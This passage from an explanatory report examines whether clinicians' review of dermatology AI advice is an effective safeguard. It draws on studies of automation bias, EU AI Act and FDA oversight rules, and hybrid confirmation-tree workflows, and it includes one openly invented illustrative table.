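Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, repeated much of that study's design with a newer model, PanDerm, on the Vienna group's online platform. Forty-one clinicians chose among the same seven diagnoses before and after seeing PanDerm's probability for each one, and their average accuracy rose from 69% to 80%. The researchers grouped clinicians by their scores on introductory exercises, which measure skill more directly than years in practice. Accuracy rose by 17 percentage points in the least competent group, 12 in the middle group and 6 in the most competent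 group.

In a separate test by Yan and colleagues on 128 skin conditions, generalists changed their diagnosis after seeing PanDerm's suggestions in 28.6% of cases, compared with 12.9% for dermatologists and dermatology trainees. The share of cases with the right diagnosis among their top three rose by 16.5 percentage points for generalists and 10.3 for the dermatology group.

Neither test separates right advice from wrong, so they show who gained and who was more willing to change their mind, but not who was misled. Judging by the model introduced above, the first half of Xu's remark could be true without the second half being true. The figures below are invented.

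| Clinician | Unaided accuracy | How often they follow advice that contradicts them | Gain when advice is right | Loss when advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 50% | 60% | 30 points | 30 points |
| Expert who seldom defers | 80% | 30% | 6 points | 24 points |
| Expert who defers like a beginner | 80% | 60% | 12 points | 48 points |

Both experts gain less from the AI than the beginner does, but they start with more correct answers that wrong advice can change. The expert who seldom defers loses slightly less than the beginner, despite following contrary advice half as often. The expert who defers as often as the beginner loses far more than the beginner does. Experience reduces the loss only if it lowers deference by a larger factor than it raises accuracy. It seems to have done so among the very experienced radiologists. However, a clinician who gains little from AI can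 still be misled by its errors.

### What would settle the question

A decisive study would give beginners and experts the same task, one that both groups do well enough unaided for wrong advice to lower their accuracy. It would use real AI errors, because the kind of error probably matters. Xu and colleagues found that people did better than the AI mainly on images with atypical symptoms or unexpected features. Participants would diagnose each case before seeing the advice. The researchers would then report the share of correct answers each group abandoned when wrong advice contradicted them, which would separate resistance to bad advice from lack of knowledge. They would measure both skill and years in practice.

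Such a study would have to be fairly large. If beginners abandon 30% of their correct answers when the AI contradicts them and experts abandon 20%, researchers would need about 290 contradicted correct answers from each group to detect the difference reliably. That is six times as many as Chanda and colleagues had in total. If experts are right on 60% of the images that the AI gets wrong, and each expert sees ten such images, about 50 experts would be enough, or somewhat more because answers from the same person tend to be similar. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, each expert would have to diagnose about 50 images to see ten that the AI gets wrong.

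## Can a clinician's review be the safeguard?

Hospitals and regulators usually respond to the risk of wrong AI advice with human oversight, in which a person reviews the AI's output and can overrule it. EU law relies on reviewers who are competent and know about automation bias. Some researchers doubt this is enough, because the advice changes the judgment of the person checking it. Others would have clinicians judge each case without seeing the AI's answer.

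### Competent reviewers who know the risk

The EU's AI Act sets special requirements for "high-risk" AI, which includes AI-enabled medical devices. Under Article 14, providers (the companies that develop a system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26(2) requires deployers, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence.

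None of this applies to medical devices yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements. The new deadline for AI under the medical device rules is 2 August 2028, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026). Most devices on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

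The requirements may also be reduced before they apply. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit them because product law already gives equal protection. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes a separate proposal that would make device law the main framework for medical AI. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a progress report from the Council of the EU.

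The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which software to regulate partly by whether clinicians can review its advice. Its current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), is not legally binding; Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes the full text. Software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA does not accept that this is possible for urgent decisions, because automation bias increases when people have no time to consider other information.

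Another condition of the exemption rules out software that analyses medical images, including dermatology images, so a skin lesion classifier remains a regulated device however carefully a doctor reviews its output. The exemption is more relevant to software that matches a patient's details to clinical guidelines. Chanda and colleagues tested something close to that kind of review by having specialists check the passages CORA cited. The specialists still gave up about a third of their correct answers when CORA contradicted them.

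The best evidence for relying on competent reviewers comes from a larger experiment. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) had 223 dermatologists, with an average of 15 years of experience, classify 24 lesions as benign or malignant before and after seeing an AI's advice. Wrong advice contradicted a correct answer 569 times, and the dermatologists kept their answer in 487 of those cases (85.6%). More experienced dermatologists relied less on the AI.

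Tschandl and colleagues proposed that confident experts should ignore the AI. This rule would protect their correct answers from faulty advice, but it would not protect experts who are unsure, which is when they defer most. It would also prevent the AI from correcting experts who are confident and wrong.

The rule of ignoring the AI when confident is harder to apply to beginners, who often switched to the AI's answer even when they seemed confident in their own. Following the rule could protect some of their correct answers, but beginners make more mistakes, so they would also miss more useful corrections.

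Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise the EU's approach in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. Article 14 requires providers to enable reviewers to be aware of automation bias, but neither providers nor hospitals have to show that reviewers resist it. The duty also falls on the provider, although the bias occurs where people use the system and depends partly on users' motivation and how their organisation works. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the Act's technical standards refer to current research on automation bias.

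They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving bias requires knowing what the right decision would have been. In dermatology, a biopsy can often settle the diagnosis. But an inspector would also need to know what the clinician thought before seeing the advice, and a clinic can record that only if the clinician makes a diagnosis before the AI's label is shown.

### How advice weakens the check

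Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, re-analysed the data from Küper and colleagues and reached a less reassuring result. Liu proposes a "stress test" that uses only cases where the AI was wrong and compares people's accuracy before and after they see its advice. Each dermatologist had five such cases. Their accuracy on these cases fell from 51.0% before the advice to 43.9% after it, a drop of 7.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 9.0).

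Because there were only two possible answers, a dermatologist who was right when the AI was wrong had caught the AI's error. The share of errors caught therefore fell by about seven points. This is consistent with the 85.6% that Küper and colleagues report, because their figure covers only cases where the dermatologist was right at first. In about half of the cases with wrong advice, the dermatologist had already made the same mistake.

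This overlap matters more than the effect of the advice. The published figures imply that the dermatologists' unaided accuracy was about 64% across all 24 images. A hospital that knew only this average might expect dermatologists to miss 36% of the AI's errors. The table compares that expectation with the results, assuming an AI that is wrong in 5 of every 24 cases, as in the experiment.

| Basis for the estimate | Share of AI errors missed | Missed errors per 1,000 cases |
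|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' average unaided accuracy | 36% | 75 |
| Their unaided accuracy where the AI was wrong | 49% | 102 |
| Their accuracy there after seeing the advice | 56% | 117 |

Of the 42 additional errors, 27 came from the dermatologists' difficulty with the same images and 15 from the influence of the advice, so hiding the advice would have prevented only the 15. The exact split may not apply elsewhere, because the researchers controlled which advice was wrong.

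Reviewers who have learned to trust an AI may also be slow to adjust when it gets worse. The only test of this in Liu's analysis involved chess players. They chose a good move in 69.6% of trials while the AI's advice was right 80% of the time. After the AI's accuracy dropped to 20%, their rate fell to 20.8% over the next five trials, then rose to 32.8% over the following five. Clinicians may react differently, but a sudden software fault would resemble this drop in accuracy more than a few scattered errors do.

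In another of Liu's re-analyses, a tutorial on logic problems helped people who had misjudged their own performance to assess it more accurately, but it had no clear effect on their accuracy when the AI was wrong (a change of −1.4 points, confidence interval −8.9 to 6.0). The participants came from an online panel, but Qazi and colleagues found that wrong advice could also mislead physicians with 20 hours of AI training.

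A clinician's review can be useful even if it isn't independent of the AI. The dermatologists still caught 44% of the AI's errors after seeing its advice, and the advice raised their overall accuracy by about one point. This kind of review reduces the number of AI errors that reach patients, but a hospital would overestimate its protection if it treated the clinician and the AI as independent safeguards.

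### Separate judgments and a tiebreaker

In the tiebreaking procedure that Berger and colleagues tested, called a hybrid confirmation tree, neither the first clinician nor the tiebreaker sees the AI's answer, so at least one clinician has chosen every final answer independently. The AI Act similarly requires at least two people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. It has no such requirement for medical diagnosis.

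To calculate what the tree gains and loses, suppose that each clinician is right with probability *h* and that everyone's errors are independent. When the AI is right, the tree fails only if both clinicians are wrong, so its accuracy is 1 − (1 − *h*)². When the AI is wrong, both clinicians must be right to overrule it, so the tree's accuracy is *h*².

The next table assumes that clinicians are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. For clinicians who see the advice, it uses rates Berger and colleagues measured. In their study, people adopted right advice that contradicted them in 34% of cases and rejected wrong advice in 80%.

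| Workflow | Accuracy when the AI is right | Accuracy when the AI is wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| AI alone | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Clinician who sees the AI's advice | 80% | 56% | 75% |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 91% | 49% | 83% |

The tree has the highest overall accuracy because it makes better use of the AI's correct answers, but it is worse than a clinician advised by the AI at catching the AI's errors.

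The same pattern appeared in the ten real datasets. The tree did better than ordinary advice overall, but when the AI was wrong, the tree did worse than ordinary advice and was about 17 points less accurate than people working alone. Tiebreakers rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, because cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. Keeping judgments separate stops the advice from influencing people, but they still have difficulty with many of the same cases.

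This is a serious objection for anyone worried about faulty AI, because the tree is weakest when the safeguard is most needed. Berger and colleagues reply that the AI was right 77% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses. The tree also detected a larger share of true positives than advised people did in every dataset, including the two on skin cancer. This suggests that it did not gain accuracy by missing more disease.

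The choice of tiebreaker matters too. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, Berger and colleagues divided people into three groups by unaided accuracy. The weakest group gained 17 points over ordinary AI advice when the tiebreaker came from the strongest group, but lost about a point when the tiebreaker was also weak. A clinic could therefore reserve its senior dermatologists for disagreements. In the dermatologist dataset that included AI explanations, the explanations did not improve on plain advice, while the tree was three points more accurate.

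These results come from combining decisions that people had already made, so no clinic has yet shown that the workflow works with patients. In practice, the tiebreaker would know that the first clinician and the AI disagreed, and might judge the case differently. Finding a second clinician for every disagreement could also be difficult where dermatologists are scarce.

### Error rates, costs and the better diagnostician

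The best arrangement depends partly on how often the AI is wrong. The results of Küper and colleagues imply that right advice raised accuracy by about 3.3 points and wrong advice lowered it by 7.1, so dermatologists would do better without the AI once more than about 32% of its advice was wrong. Compared with ordinary advice, the tree gained 10.4 points where the AI was right and lost 11.9 where it was wrong, so the AI would have to be wrong about 47% of the time to cancel the tree's advantage. Both calculations assume that people would not change their behaviour as the AI got worse.

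The harm done by each error can also change the answer. With an AI that is wrong 23% of the time, the tree's advantage would disappear if mistakes on the cases the AI gets wrong did about three times as much harm as mistakes on other cases. That is conceivable if the AI's errors are mostly missed melanomas and the other mistakes mostly lead to needless biopsies. A hospital therefore needs to know what kinds of errors its AI makes, as well as how many.

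It also needs to know whether its reviewers are better than the AI. In the experiment by Küper and colleagues, the AI was right in 19 of 24 cases (79%), while the dermatologists were right only about 65% of the time with its help. They caught roughly 490 of its errors but gave a wrong answer at least 1,245 times when it was right, mostly because they accepted only 10% of its valid corrections. Their review would have been better than using the AI alone only if the errors they caught were, on average, at least two and a half times as harmful as the errors they introduced. The researchers set the AI's accuracy, so the result illustrates the problem but is not an estimate for any real system.

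The test by Anriot and colleagues, published in *JAMA Dermatology* in 2026, gives a more realistic comparison because 652 physicians diagnosed cases from the same set as the AI models. According to The ASCO Post, experts with more than ten years of dermoscopy experience were right in 74.2% of cases, compared with 72.2% for the best model, a version of PanDerm. Physicians with less than a year of experience were right in 59.1%. The model did better than physicians with under three years of experience and about as well as those with three to ten.

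These figures suggest that, if the reviewer's errors and the model's were unrelated, an expert would be right in about 53% of the disagreements in which one of them had the correct diagnosis, and a beginner in only about 36%. A beginner who overruled the model in every disagreement would therefore introduce more errors than they corrected, and even an expert would gain little.

Experts have a clearer advantage in finding cancers, with the highest sensitivity for malignant lesions. The model was strongest at recognising harmless lesions, with a specificity of 94% compared with 65% for physicians overall. Its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 82%, which implies that it missed roughly 30% of malignant lesions. Experts' time may therefore be best spent checking the lesions that the AI classifies as benign, as dermatologists did with DERM's proposed discharges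 at the hospital in North West England.
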